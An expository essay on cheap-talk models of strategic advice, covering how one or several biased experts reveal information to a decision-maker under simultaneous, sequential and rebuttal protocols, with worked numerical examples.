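# Consulting several biased experts: cheap talk with many senders and many dimensions

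## What one biased expert reveals, and what full revelation means

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and that the listener cannot check. Economists and political scientists use it to model advice, such as a committee's advice to a legislature, a seller's to a buyer, or a department's to a minister. In each case the adviser knows something that the other side has to act on, and the two would choose different actions even if both knew all the facts. The basic result for a single adviser, from 1982, is that the adviser passes on only a coarse version of the facts.

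Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, asked whether adding a second biased adviser draws out the information that a single one would withhold. Their two experts speak in turn, and other economists have asked the same question about experts who speak at the same time. Wolitzky points out in *Lecture 4* (2024), his MIT slides on cheap talk, that if competition between advisers does draw out the information, the pessimism of the 1982 single-adviser result is open to question.

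### The running example

The simplest version of the problem is the leading example in Sobel's lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2007). The state is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An expert (game theorists usually say "sender") observes θ, but the decision-maker does not. The expert sends a message, the decision-maker chooses an action y, and the game ends.

The decision-maker's loss from action y is (y − θ)², so the best action for the decision-maker is θ. The expert's loss is (y − θ − b)², so the expert prefers θ + b, where b > 0 is the expert's bias. For example, θ might be the right budget for an agency, and the expert might be the agency's head, who always wants somewhat more.

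The message appears in neither formula, so reporting 0.9 rather than 0.2, truthfully or not, affects the expert's payoff only through the decision-maker's response. Frechette (2017) distinguishes cheap talk from two related families of models by whether messages are verifiable and whether the informed party can make a commitment. In cheap talk, the expert can send any message in any state and makes no prior commitment. In models of disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, the expert can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie. In Bayesian persuasion, the subject of a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow, the expert commits to a binding reporting rule before learning the state.

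The decision-maker in a cheap-talk game makes no commitment either. A threat to ignore the expert, or to do something foolish if the expert seems to be lying, is credible only if the decision-maker would want to carry it out when the time came.

The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies the expert's message in each state, and the decision-maker's action and belief about the state after each message. The expert's message must be the best one given how the decision-maker responds, and the decision-maker's action must be the best one given the belief. The belief must follow from Bayes' rule after any message that the expert's strategy produces. After any other message, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the definition doesn't restrict the belief. With one expert this gap is harmless, because the decision-maker can treat an unused message like one of the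 used ones.

There is always an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the expert's messages are unrelated to the state and the decision-maker ignores them. The decision-maker does best to choose 1/2 because the messages contain no information, and the expert has no reason to send informative ones because they would be ignored. The expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.0833. Full revelation is the opposite extreme, an equilibrium in which the decision-maker learns the state exactly, whatever it is, and loses nothing.

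In some conflicts, such as Wolitzky's example of a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. The conflict in the running example is milder, since both parties want a higher action when the state is higher and disagree only about how high the action should be.

### Why the expert cannot just tell the truth

Suppose the decision-maker takes every report at face value. If b = 1/40 and the true state is 0.4, the expert wants an action of 0.425 and can get it by reporting 0.425. If the decision-maker corrects for this by subtracting 1/40 from every report, the expert can report 0.45 instead. The same problem arises under any code that lets the decision-maker work out the state exactly, because when the state is 0.4, the expert prefers to send the message meant for 0.425. So with one expert and a continuous range of states, full revelation fails for every positive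 b.

The continuous range matters here because it lets the expert shade the report by just a little. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A bias of 3/16 still rules out full honesty, since in state 0 the expert's loss is (3/16)² from telling the truth and only (1/16)² from claiming 1/4. But with a bias below 1/8, the expert is honest because the smallest available lie overshoots the expert's target by more than the truth falls short of it.

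When the states themselves are continuous, vague messages can do the same work. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that equilibrium always takes this form: the range of states splits into intervals, and the expert reports, in effect, only which interval the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original existence proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself was right.)

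### Where the breaks fall

The decision-maker chooses the midpoint of whichever interval the expert reports, because states are equally likely and the loss is quadratic. If two neighbouring intervals run from p to q and from q to r, the two messages lead to the actions (p + q)/2 and (q + r)/2.

Now consider an expert who observes a state exactly at the break, q. If this expert strictly preferred the upper action, so would an expert in a state slightly below q, who would then send the wrong message. If the expert at q strictly preferred the lower action, the same trouble would arise just above. The expert at the break must therefore be indifferent, which means that the expert's ideal action, q + b, lies exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

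q + b = (p + 2q + r)/4, which rearranges to (r − q) = (q − p) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the expert is indifferent between the two adjacent actions at each break, the expert will also report the interval honestly in every other state, because the higher the state, the more the expert favors the higher action.

The intervals lengthen because this expert is tempted to exaggerate, and the equilibrium deters exaggeration by making high messages vague. With b = 1/40, an expert who sees 0.2 would like an action of 0.225. The honest message brings an action of 0.2, while the next message up brings 0.45, which is far too high even for this expert.

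The growing lengths also limit how many intervals can fit. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths must satisfy Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. For ℓ to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The number of intervals is finite even if the distribution is not uniform. For any two equilibrium actions, there is a state at which the expert is indifferent between them, and both parties' ideal actions for that state lie between the two. Those ideal actions differ by b, so the equilibrium actions are at least b apart, and only finitely many fit into a bounded range.

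For b = 1/40 the largest N is 4, because five intervals would leave the first with length zero. The lengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the breaks fall at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the decision-maker chooses 0.05, 0.2, 0.45 or 0.8. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the expected loss. The four contributions sum to 0.0083, a tenth of the babbling loss, so an expert with a small bias is quite useful.

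For b = 1/9 only two intervals fit, with the break at 5/18, so the expert can say little more than "low" or "not low". The expected loss is 0.0332, about four times as large as before.

An equilibrium with two intervals requires b < 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium, so the expert reveals nothing, even though both parties still want the action to rise with the state.

### Several equilibria, and who pays for the bias

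Whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with every smaller number of intervals. At b = 1/40 there are four equilibria, with one, two, three and four intervals, and their expected losses are 0.0833, 0.0215, 0.0109 and 0.0083. Sobel and Crawford argued for focusing on the one with the most intervals because, before the expert learns the state, both parties prefer it.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel gave a further reason for focusing on the most informative equilibrium in 2008, and both sets of lecture slides summarise it. An expert with an upward bias who says "the state is as low as it can be" should be believable, since hardly anyone would want to fake that. An equilibrium therefore looks suspect if an expert in state 0 would rather have the decision-maker know the state. In the babbling equilibrium at b = 1/40, this expert wants a decision of 0.025 but gets 0.5, and would much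 prefer to reveal the state and get 0. Only the four-interval equilibrium passes this test. The argument needs extra assumptions, such as a small chance that the expert is honest, so it makes the most informative equilibrium a sensible default rather than a certainty.

Both parties prefer more information, even though the expert is the one withholding it. With quadratic losses, the expert's expected loss is the decision-maker's expected loss plus b². The expert's bias does not raise the action on average, because the decision-maker anticipates it and corrects for it. The bias only destroys information, which leaves both worse off. An expert able to commit in advance, as in Bayesian persuasion, would promise complete honesty in this example. Without commitment, the expert would no longer want to keep that promise after seeing the state.

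The decision-maker could instead delegate the decision to the expert, which provides a useful benchmark. The expert would choose θ + b, so the decision-maker's loss would be b². At b = 1/40 that is about 0.0006, against 0.0083 from listening to advice. At b = 1/9 it is 0.0123, against 0.0332. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, credit a 2002 paper by Dessein with the general point that delegating to the expert beats consulting the expert if the bias is small enough. A decision-maker who wants to keep control and still do better than delegation needs more information, and another expert is the obvious source.

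### What a second expert adds

Suppose two experts with biases b₁ and b₂ observe the same θ, and each sends a message. The equilibrium conditions are as before, except that each expert's strategy must now be optimal given the other's as well.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, call an equilibrium fully revealing if no two states produce the same pair of messages. The two messages together must identify the state, but neither has to do so alone. In a truthful equilibrium, the simplest case, each expert reports θ. Building on a result of the economist Marco Battaglini, Ambrus and Takahashi show that if any fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is a truthful one with the same outcome. One can therefore settle whether full revelation is possible by looking only at truthful equilibria.

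A proof that two experts can reveal everything shows only that a fully revealing equilibrium exists. Babbling is also an equilibrium however many experts there are, so the proof doesn't predict that they will reveal everything. Wolitzky calls full revelation an extreme type of result and thinks partial revelation is more realistic even with several experts, though he finds little work on that case.

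In a proposed equilibrium where a single expert reports the state truthfully, the decision-maker cannot detect a lie. A report of 0.425 when the state is 0.4 looks exactly like an honest report when the state is 0.425. A second expert can make a lie detectable. If both are supposed to report the state, and one reports 0.4 while the other reports 0.5, at least one has deviated from the equilibrium. Ambrus and Takahashi call such reports incompatible, meaning they could not occur together if both experts followed their strategies.

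The decision-maker still has to act after hearing these conflicting reports. In a truthful equilibrium the combination has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the decision-maker should then believe. As Ambrus and Lu note, nothing restricts that belief, so it can be any distribution over the possible states. Under quadratic loss, the best action is the mean of this distribution, so any action between 0 and 1 is optimal under some belief. The definition of equilibrium would allow the decision-maker to hear 0.4 and 0.5, conclude that the state is 0, and act accordingly.

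When the two reports conflict, the decision-maker cannot tell which expert lied, so the response must deter both from lying. Suppose the first expert reports 0.4 and the second reports 0.5. The state may be 0.4, with the second expert exaggerating, or 0.5, with the first understating it. The decision-maker therefore needs one action that the second expert likes no better than 0.4 when the state is 0.4, and that the first expert likes no better than 0.5 when the state is 0.5. Whether such an action exists between 0 and 1 for every pair of reports that could conflict depends on the size and direction of the two biases.

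## Simultaneous reports on a one-dimensional question

Two experts report simultaneously if neither hears the other's report before sending their own, even if they send them at different times. Neither can then tailor a report to what the other has said. In the working-paper version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (1999) took this to be the normal case, because policy makers do not generally disclose their experts' advice.

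### Two experts who lean the same way

Suppose both experts want a higher action than the decision-maker does, so b₁ and b₂ are both positive. The decision-maker can then get them to report truthfully by acting on the lower of the two reports. If the first expert reports 0.4 and the second reports 0.5, the decision-maker chooses 0.4.

To check the rule, suppose the state is 0.4 and the second expert reports it truthfully. If the first expert also tells the truth, the action is 0.4. If the first expert exaggerates, the action is still 0.4, because the second expert's report is now the lower one. If the first expert understates and reports 0.3, the action falls to 0.3, which is worse for this expert, who wants an action above 0.4. The same reasoning applies to the second expert and to every other state, so neither expert can gain by lying.

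The decision-maker's behavior also has to be optimal. When the reports match, the decision-maker knows the state and acts on it. When they conflict, the decision-maker believes the lower one. The definition of equilibrium permits that belief, and the best action under this belief equals the lower report.

This argument does not depend on the size of the biases. In the running example, a single expert with a bias of 1/4 or more reveals nothing, but two such experts can reveal everything if both lean upward. (If both lean downward, the decision-maker acts on the higher report.) Battaglini credits this equilibrium to Krishna and Morgan, who were more interested in experts who speak in turn. The same strategies fail when experts speak in turn, even if both experts lean the same way.

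One weak point is that an expert who always reports 1 does exactly as well against an honest colleague as one who tells the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi remove this indifference with a harsher response, in which the decision-maker chooses 0 after any disagreement. Lies in either direction then hurt an upward-biased expert, except when the state is already 0. But a decision-maker who hears 0.80 and 0.81 has to act as if the state were 0.

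### Two experts who pull in opposite directions

The lower-report rule fails if one of the experts wants a lower action. If the state is 0.4 and that expert would like 0.3, they can get it by reporting 0.3. Acting on the higher report instead lets the other expert raise the action in the same way.

To see what could work instead, let the upward-biased expert have bias b₁ and report u, and let the downward-biased expert have bias −b₂ and report d. An expert who considers lying expects the other to be honest, so after a conflict the decision-maker has two possible lies to deter:

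- If the state is d, the upward-biased expert lied. This expert's ideal action is d + b₁, and honesty would have brought d, which is too low by b₁. Any action less than b₁ away from the ideal would reward the lie. These are the actions strictly between d and d + 2b₁.
- If the state is u, the downward-biased expert lied. This expert's ideal action is u − b₂, so the actions that would reward the lie are those strictly between u − 2b₂ and u.

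The decision-maker doesn't know which expert lied, so the punishing action must lie outside both forbidden intervals. A fully revealing equilibrium exists exactly when such an action is available for every pair of conflicting reports. Ambrus and Takahashi state this condition for any number of dimensions, with balls in place of intervals. The condition doesn't depend on the prior probabilities of the states, whereas with one expert they help to determine where the intervals break.

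The test also explains why biases in the same direction are easy to handle. If both experts lean upward, each forbidden interval starts at one of the reports and runs upward, so the lower report is always outside both intervals.

If the experts have opposing biases of 0.2 each, and the upward-biased expert reports 0.6 while the downward-biased one reports 0.3, the forbidden intervals run from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.2 to 0.6. Together they rule out everything between 0.2 and 0.7, so the punishment must be at most 0.2 or at least 0.7, which is outside the range of the two reports.

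Averaging the two reports would be a mistake because it gives each expert a reason to exaggerate. If the state is 0.3, the upward-biased expert wants 0.5. When the other expert honestly reports 0.3, claiming 0.6 produces an average of 0.45, which the upward-biased expert much prefers to the 0.3 that an honest report would produce. The downward-biased expert has the same incentive to understate when the state is 0.6.

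If the reports are the other way round, a compromise works. Suppose the upward-biased expert reports 0.3 and the downward-biased one reports 0.6. The forbidden intervals now run from 0.6 to 1 and from −0.1 to 0.3, and any action from 0.3 to 0.6 avoids both. If the decision-maker chooses 0.45, whichever expert lied has moved the action away from their own ideal and so gains nothing by lying.

Small disagreements require the largest responses. With biases of 0.2, if the upward-biased expert's report is higher by 0.4 or more, the decision-maker can act on either report. But if the upward-biased expert says 0.50 and the other says 0.49, the forbidden intervals cover everything between 0.10 and 0.89, so the decision-maker has to move the action by about 0.4 in response to a gap of 0.01.

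### When a punishment always exists

A problem can arise only when the upward-biased expert gives the higher report (u > d). The lowest action, 0, is never in that expert's forbidden interval, which starts at d, and it is outside the other expert's interval if u is at least 2b₂. By the same reasoning, the highest action, 1, is outside both intervals if d is at most 1 − 2b₁.

Both ends therefore fail only if u < 2b₂ and d > 1 − 2b₁. Since d is below u, this requires 1 − 2b₁ < 2b₂, or b₁ + b₂ > 1/2. If the two bias sizes sum to at most 1/2, at least one of 0 and 1 always works as a punishment, so full revelation is possible.

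If the sum exceeds 1/2, then for some pairs of reports no action works as a punishment. Suppose the biases are 0.3 each, the upward-biased expert reports 0.55, and the other reports 0.45. The forbidden intervals run from 0.45 to 1.05 and from −0.05 to 0.55, which together cover every action from 0 to 1. Whatever the decision-maker would do after these reports, one of the experts has a profitable lie. So there is no truthful equilibrium, and therefore no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind, since each would have a truthful equivalent.

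Battaglini proved this threshold in the 1999 working paper, and Ambrus and Takahashi cite it from his 2002 published version. In his notation, where the state lies between −W and W, full revelation fails exactly when the bias sizes sum to more than W, which is half the width of the range. On an unbounded line, full revelation never fails, because some action is always far enough away to deter both experts.

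According to Battaglini, Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 paper on legislative committees found an equilibrium without full revelation but did not prove that no fully revealing equilibrium existed. In another 2001 paper, *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, Krishna and Morgan showed that a legislature free to amend proposals can reach full efficiency with opposing committee members.

Battaglini also gives an example of a complete rule for the decision-maker. In the running example with biases of 0.2, the decision-maker acts on the reports if they agree. If the upward-biased expert gives the lower report, the decision-maker chooses the midpoint between the two. If that expert gives the higher report, the decision-maker chooses 0 when that higher report is 0.4 or more, and 1 when it is less than 0.4.

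A single expert with an upward bias of 0.2 can say only whether the state is below 0.1, which leaves an expected loss of 0.061. Adding a second expert with a downward bias of 0.2 can bring the loss to zero. Two opposing experts can reveal the state fully even at the threshold, where each has a bias of 1/4 and would reveal nothing alone.

When the biases are too large for full revelation, the decision-maker's loss varies widely. Ambrus and Takahashi show that the errors never occur only at isolated states. With biases of 0.3, for example, every equilibrium has an error of at least some fixed size either in all states close to 0.45 or in all states close to 0.55. But the overall loss can be small. Suppose one expert has an upward bias of 0.6 and the other a downward bias of 0.01. Full revelation is impossible, yet the decision-maker could listen only to the second expert and have an expected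 loss of 0.0033, about a twenty-fifth of the loss from babbling.

### What the argument assumes

An expert tempted to lie is supposed to reason that the other expert saw the same state and will report it, so the two reports will disagree. The decision-maker, who knows which way each expert leans, will then choose an action that the liar likes no better than the one an honest report would have led to. This reasoning depends on four premises, each open to objection.

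1. Both experts know the same state. If they can make mistakes, honest experts will sometimes disagree, and a conflict no longer proves that anyone lied. Battaglini considers experts who, with a small probability, unknowingly observe a random draw instead of the state. Bayes' rule then determines what to believe after any pair of reports, and he proves that no truthful equilibrium on a line survives, whatever the biases and however wide the range. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) drops the premise in another way, by letting the experts choose what information to acquire.

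2. The decision-maker knows the biases. The lower-report rule needs only their direction. With opposing biases, upper limits on their sizes are enough, because a smaller bias shrinks the forbidden interval. Not knowing the direction is more serious, since a downward-biased expert could exploit the lower-report rule. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study questions with several dimensions where the decision-maker is unsure of both direction and size. They prove that if full revelation is possible at all, it is possible with only small punishments for small deviations. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019), in *Fake Experts*, reach a less encouraging result. Some of their experts share the decision-maker's preferences, others have preferences that don't depend on the state, and the decision-maker can't be sure which are which.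 When this uncertainty is large, qualified majority voting becomes the best form of communication, and the decision-maker no longer benefits from having some experts who are better informed than others.

3. The experts do not collude. Battaglini points out that the equilibrium with like biases is vulnerable here. Suppose the biases are 0.1 and 0.2 and the state is 0.4. If the experts agree to report 0.5, the decision-maker sees matching reports and chooses 0.5, which both experts prefer to 0.4. Neither wants to break the agreement, because a higher report would change nothing and a lower one would reduce the action. Opposing biases give some protection, since any action above the true state hurts one expert and any action below it hurts the other. A third expert would make a lone lie harmless whatever the biases, because the decision-maker could act on the two reports that still match. Two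 experts who lied together would then outvote the honest one.

4. The decision-maker may hold any belief after a contradiction. When the upward-biased expert reports 0.6 and the other reports 0.3, an action of 0.2 is optimal only if the decision-maker expects the state to be 0.2 on average. If either expert were honest, the state would be 0.3 or 0.6, and no average of those is as low as 0.2. So the decision-maker has to suspect that both reports are false, although a single lie would explain the conflict. Battaglini himself calls such equilibria "just a theoretical possibility" and does not claim that they are plausible. The lower-report rule needs a milder belief, namely that the higher of two upward-biased experts is the one exaggerating. A decision-maker who could commit in advance would need no such belief, and could simply promise to do something bad for everyone if the reports disagreed.

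Even if all four premises hold, the experts and the decision-maker might settle on a different equilibrium, so it is hard to say how much a second expert is worth. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study this problem in a related model where larger lies cost more and the decision-maker chooses between only two actions. They note that either one source or two can come out ahead, depending on which equilibrium is picked for each case. A sufficiently skeptical decision-maker learns almost everything from a single source and can do better than with two opposing ones. When they select equilibria by the same criterion in both cases, adding an opposing source helps the decision-maker if that source's cost of lying is high enough.

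## Advice given in turn: like biases, opposing biases and rebuttal

Often the second expert already knows what the first one said. A patient seeking a second opinion tells the new doctor what the old one recommended, and a referee may see the earlier reviews. In Krishna and Morgan's model of this case, both experts observe θ. The first sends a message, the second hears it and sends another, and the decision-maker acts after hearing both. Everything else is as in the running example. In this section, b₁ and b₂ are the sizes of the first and second speakers' biases.

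They first show that no perfect Bayesian equilibrium of this game is fully revealing, whatever the experts' biases. The reason depends on whether the experts are biased in the same direction.

Suppose two experts who both have an upward bias of 0.1 give advice in turn, and that there is a fully revealing equilibrium. When the state is 0.45, the action is 0.45, but the second expert's ideal is 0.55, so they would prefer any action between 0.45 and 0.65. Once the first expert has sent the message for 0.45, then, no message from the second can lead to an action in that range. Now suppose the state is 0.4 and the first expert sends the message for 0.45 anyway. The second expert's ideal is now 0.5, and the closest available action is 0.45, so they send the message that leads to it. The first expert's ideal is also 0.5, so they gain by lying, which contradicts the assumption that the equilibrium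 is fully revealing.

If the experts had reported simultaneously, the lower-report rule would have made this lie pointless. Because the second expert hears the first report, the two can coordinate without meeting, with much the same effect as collusion.

If the experts have opposing biases, the problem arises only at one end of the range. Suppose the first expert is biased downward and the second upward, again by 0.1 each. The state is 0.95, but the first expert sends the message for 0.9. By the same reasoning as before, no action between 0.9 and 1.1 can then be available to the second expert. Actions above 1 are never optimal for the decision-maker, so no action above 0.9 is available. The second expert wants 1.05 but can get no more than 0.9, which the first expert prefers to the 0.95 that a truthful message would produce.

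If the range had no upper end, the second expert could always answer with something high enough, so opposing experts who speak in turn could reveal everything. *Strategic Communication Games* (Miura 2012) traces this result to a footnote by Krishna and Morgan.

### Like biases: the second expert does harm

Krishna and Morgan show that when two experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker never gains from consulting both and does best to ask only the less biased one.

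The two experts of the running example, with upward biases of 1/40 and 1/9, illustrate the problem with combining advice. When consulted alone, the first divides the range of states at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an expected loss of 0.0083, and the second divides it at about 0.278. If both still reported this way when consulted together, overlaying their reports would give five intervals and reduce the loss slightly, to 0.0081.

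But the overlay is not an equilibrium, because the extra line changes the actions on either side of it. Without the line, the decision-maker chose 0.2 for all states between 0.1 and 0.3. With a line at 0.278, the decision-maker chooses 0.289 for states between 0.278 and 0.3. When the state is just above 0.3, the more loyal expert wants an action of about 0.325. That is much closer to 0.289 than to 0.45, the action that follows an honest report, so this expert now understates the state.

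The lines have to move until neither expert wants to report the wrong interval. If the more loyal expert speaks first, then with suitable beliefs after unexpected messages, there is an equilibrium in which the first expert draws lines at 0.014 and 0.128 and the second draws one at 0.342. This gives four intervals, as many as when the more loyal expert advises alone, but the top one now covers almost two-thirds of the range. The expected loss is 0.0247, three times the loss from consulting only the more loyal expert.

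Splitting the task differently between the experts reduces the loss only a little. The loss is lowest, at 0.0212, when the first expert reports whether the state is above or below 0.452 and the second reports whether it is above or below 0.004, near the very bottom of the range.

The reason is that each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. A smaller increase is better for the decision-maker because it leaves room for more intervals of more even length. At a boundary set by the expert with b = 1/9, the length must increase by 0.444, compared with 0.1 at a boundary set by the other expert.

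Two experts cannot support a step shorter than four times the smaller bias, which is the length the more loyal expert achieves when consulted alone. If a step were shorter, both experts would prefer the upper action in a state just below the break. The first expert could then send the message meant for states just above the break. The second would either go along or choose an action between the two, and the first expert prefers both results to the honest outcome.

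Krishna and Morgan prove this for monotonic equilibria, those in which a higher state never leads to a lower action. This is a natural class, but the proof doesn't cover non-monotonic equilibria. The contrast with simultaneous advice is still remarkable, since the same two experts can reveal everything when they advise simultaneously.

### Opposing biases: each expert draws the line the other cannot

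Suppose the first expert has an upward bias of 1/12 and the second a downward bias of 1/12. If consulted alone, the first can say only whether the state is below 1/3, and the expected loss is 0.028. The second, if consulted alone, can say only whether the state is above 2/3, and the expected loss is the same.

Together, the two experts can sustain cutoffs at 2/9 and 7/9. The upward-biased expert says whether the state is below 2/9. If it isn't, the downward-biased expert says whether it is above 7/9. The decision-maker chooses 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9, and the expected loss falls to 0.016.

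This works because each expert is credible about the end of the range they would rather not report. The intervals grow by 1/3 at the first line and shrink by 1/3 at the second. With two upward-biased experts, they would have to keep growing.

Krishna and Morgan also describe a much better equilibrium, which they call semi-revealing. The first expert is biased downward and the second is biased upward by b₂, with the first at least as biased as the second. The decision-maker learns the state exactly whenever it is at most 1 − 2b₂. Above that point, the first expert reports only that the state is high, and the decision-maker chooses 1 − b₂, the midpoint of the remaining interval.

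When the two reports disagree, the decision-maker supposes that the first is true and checks whether the second expert would then gain if the second report were followed instead. If so, the second report is self-serving, and the decision-maker acts on the first. Otherwise the decision-maker acts on the second.

Suppose b₂ = 0.1 and the first expert reports 0.4. The second expert's self-serving answers are then those strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If the state were 0.4, the second expert would want 0.5, and so would prefer any action in that range to 0.4. An answer of 0.6 is not self-serving, because it is as far from 0.5 as 0.4 is.

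Suppose the true state is 0.5 and the first expert reports 0.4, hoping to pull the action down. The second expert answers 0.6, which is the action they want, and the decision-maker believes it. The first expert ends up with an action of 0.6, whereas an honest report would have led to 0.5.

A smaller lie doesn't help the first expert either. If the first expert reports 0.45, answers up to 0.65 are self-serving. The second expert prefers 0.65 to 0.45 and so replies 0.65, which puts the action further from the first expert's ideal than before. If the first expert exaggerates and reports 0.55, the second agrees, and the action is again too high for the first. No false report by the first expert brings the action below the true state, however strong this expert's downward bias.

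If the first expert tells the truth, every answer the second expert would prefer is self-serving, so the second gains nothing by objecting. The decision-maker therefore hears two matching reports.

In the example of the lie, the second expert's correction is also false, since 0.6 is as far from the truth as 0.4. The decision-maker is fooled, but only after a first report that never occurs in equilibrium. The first expert stays honest because the second could exploit a lie.

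This belief is also more plausible than some of those needed for simultaneous reports, because the decision-maker always believes one of the experts.

The remaining losses are small when b₂ is small. The decision-maker errs only in the top interval, which has length 2b₂, so the expected loss is (2b₂)³/12. With biases of 1/12, this is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0069 from delegating the decision to either expert, 0.016 in the equilibrium with three intervals and 0.028 with one expert.

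Two experts can be informative together even when neither would be alone. A single expert with a bias of 0.3 reveals nothing. If two experts have biases of this size in opposite directions and speak in turn, the decision-maker learns the state whenever it is at most 0.4, and the expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.018. With these biases, neither sequential nor simultaneous reports can achieve full revelation.

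### Extremists, and who should speak last

The formula 1 − 2b₂ reaches zero when b₂ is 1/2. Krishna and Morgan call an expert with a bias of 1/2 or more an extremist. An extremist can't act as a check on the first speaker. For example, after a first report of 0.1, an upward-biased extremist would have to answer at least 1.1 to pass the self-serving test, but no state is that high.

Two extremists with opposing biases reveal nothing. The second expert can't punish the first one's lies, and the first is far too biased to be informative alone. This pair is the exception to Krishna and Morgan's finding that consulting both experts generally helps when their biases are opposed.

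When only one expert is an extremist, whether the extremist's advice helps depends on who speaks first. Suppose one expert has a downward bias of 0.6 and the other an upward bias of 0.1. If the extremist speaks first, the experts disclose every state up to 0.8 in the semi-revealing equilibrium, and the expected loss is 0.0007.

If the moderate expert speaks first, the extremist replies second. The extremist wants to lower the action just as much when the moderate expert is honest as when the moderate expert exaggerates, so no reply appeals to the extremist only after a lie. The decision-maker might as well hear only the moderate expert, whose advice leaves a loss of 0.031, more than forty times the loss when the extremist speaks first.

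A decision-maker who wants the semi-revealing outcome should therefore have the more biased expert report first and the less biased one respond. The decision-maker needs good information about the size of the second expert's bias, b₂, because it determines which responses are self-serving. For the first expert, the decision-maker only needs to know the direction of the bias and that it is at least as large as the second's.

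### What a rebuttal adds

In the semi-revealing equilibrium, the first expert can be vague when the state is near the top of its range, because the second expert has no room to object. Krishna and Morgan show that when the experts have opposing biases, the decision-maker can make full revelation possible by letting the first expert reply to the second.

One scheme that does this keeps the self-serving test for first reports up to 1 − 2b₂ and uses the reply only for reports above that point. Suppose each bias is 0.1 in size and the first expert leans downward. The state is 0.9, but the first expert reports 0.85, and the second objects that it is 0.9. The decision-maker then chooses 0.9 if the first expert concedes and 0.7 if the first expert insists.

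The first expert's ideal action is 0.8, so 0.7 is no better than 0.9. The first expert therefore has no reason to insist, and the lie gains nothing. But if the state had been 0.85, the first expert's ideal would have been 0.75, and insisting would have been the better choice. The resulting action of 0.7 would have hurt the second expert, who wanted 0.95. The second expert therefore objects only when the first has understated the state.

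The reply works because the first expert's own choice reveals which of the two reports is true. A downward-biased expert is more willing to accept a low action when the state is low, so the decision-maker responds to insistence with an action low enough that only an honest first expert would insist. This punishing action must lie within the range of possible states. In the scheme it is 2b₁ below the state that the second expert claims, so the scheme covers the whole range only if the two bias sizes sum to at most 1/2. The same limit applies to full revelation with simultaneous reports.

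The weakness is also familiar. After hearing 0.85, 0.9 and an insistent reply, the decision-maker chooses 0.7, which neither expert proposed. The belief behind that choice has little justification except that the definition of equilibrium permits it.

Allowing a rebuttal doesn't help the decision-maker when the experts have like biases. If both want a higher action and the first exaggerates slightly, the second is pleased with the result and raises no objection for the first to answer. The extra round of talk therefore adds no new check on either expert.

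These predictions depend heavily on the direction of the biases, and people may not behave as predicted. In a laboratory experiment, Minozzi and Woon (2019) found that a second opinion didn't help decision-makers, whether the advisers' interests were aligned or opposed.

### When the experts know different things

An earlier model reached the opposite conclusion about sequential advice. Austen-Smith (1993), in *Interested Experts and Policy Advice*, studied a legislature that refers a bill to two specialist committees, either at the same time or one after the other. The legislature can amend whatever comes back, so the committees' proposals are cheap talk. Austen-Smith found that sequential referral could convey more information than simultaneous referral.

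In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts observe the exact state, whereas in Austen-Smith's each receives a noisy signal with only two possible values. Both the noise and the coarseness of the signal matter.

Experts have less reason to lie when their information is coarse, as in Wolitzky's example with four states. Suppose an expert sees only "high" or "low", and the chance of seeing "high" equals θ. A decision-maker who trusts the report chooses 2/3 after "high" and 1/3 after "low". An expert with an upward bias of 0.1 who has seen "low" wants the decision-maker to choose about 0.43. Claiming "high" would lead to 0.67, which is further from 0.43 than 0.33 is, so the expert tells the truth. The same is true for any upward bias up to 1/6, so a second expert isn't needed to prevent exaggeration.

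When both experts know the state, simultaneous reports are useful because they expose contradictions. If the second expert hears the first report before giving advice, that advantage is lost, and the second expert learns nothing new about the state. When the experts have separate noisy signals, a contradiction no longer proves that someone lied, so simultaneous reporting loses its advantage, and the first report gives the second expert new information. Migrow likewise finds that, for a wide range of cases with dispersed information, a well-designed chain of experts works better than having each one report directly to the decision-maker.

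Austen-Smith's result and Krishna and Morgan's are compatible because they apply to different situations. Krishna and Morgan's applies when the second expert is there to check the first, roughly as a second doctor does when reading the same scan. A specialist who runs a different test is more like the second expert in Austen-Smith's case, who contributes a separate piece of evidence.

Krishna and Morgan's equilibria are also fragile when both experts make small errors. The self-serving test switches abruptly from one report to the other, and honest experts with slightly different observations would repeatedly trigger it. Glynia's *Essays on Information Economics* (2022) repairs the test by having the decision-maker widen the range of answers treated as self-serving to allow for the largest disagreement that honest error could produce. Full revelation is impossible, but if the experts have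 opposing biases and everyone knows how the errors arise, the decision-maker can learn exactly what the first expert observed.

### Hidden biases and other orders of speaking

The self-serving test is of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know what the second expert wants. In *Advice from Multiple Experts*, Li (2011) works through an example in which two perfectly informed experts each have private information about their own bias. In this example, two experts are still better than one. Simultaneous advice transmits information most efficiently, followed by sequential advice, and then by a hierarchy in which the second expert only decides whether to block the first expert's message. The hierarchy does moderately well given that the decision-maker receives only one message. For some preferences, however, simultaneous advice comes last.

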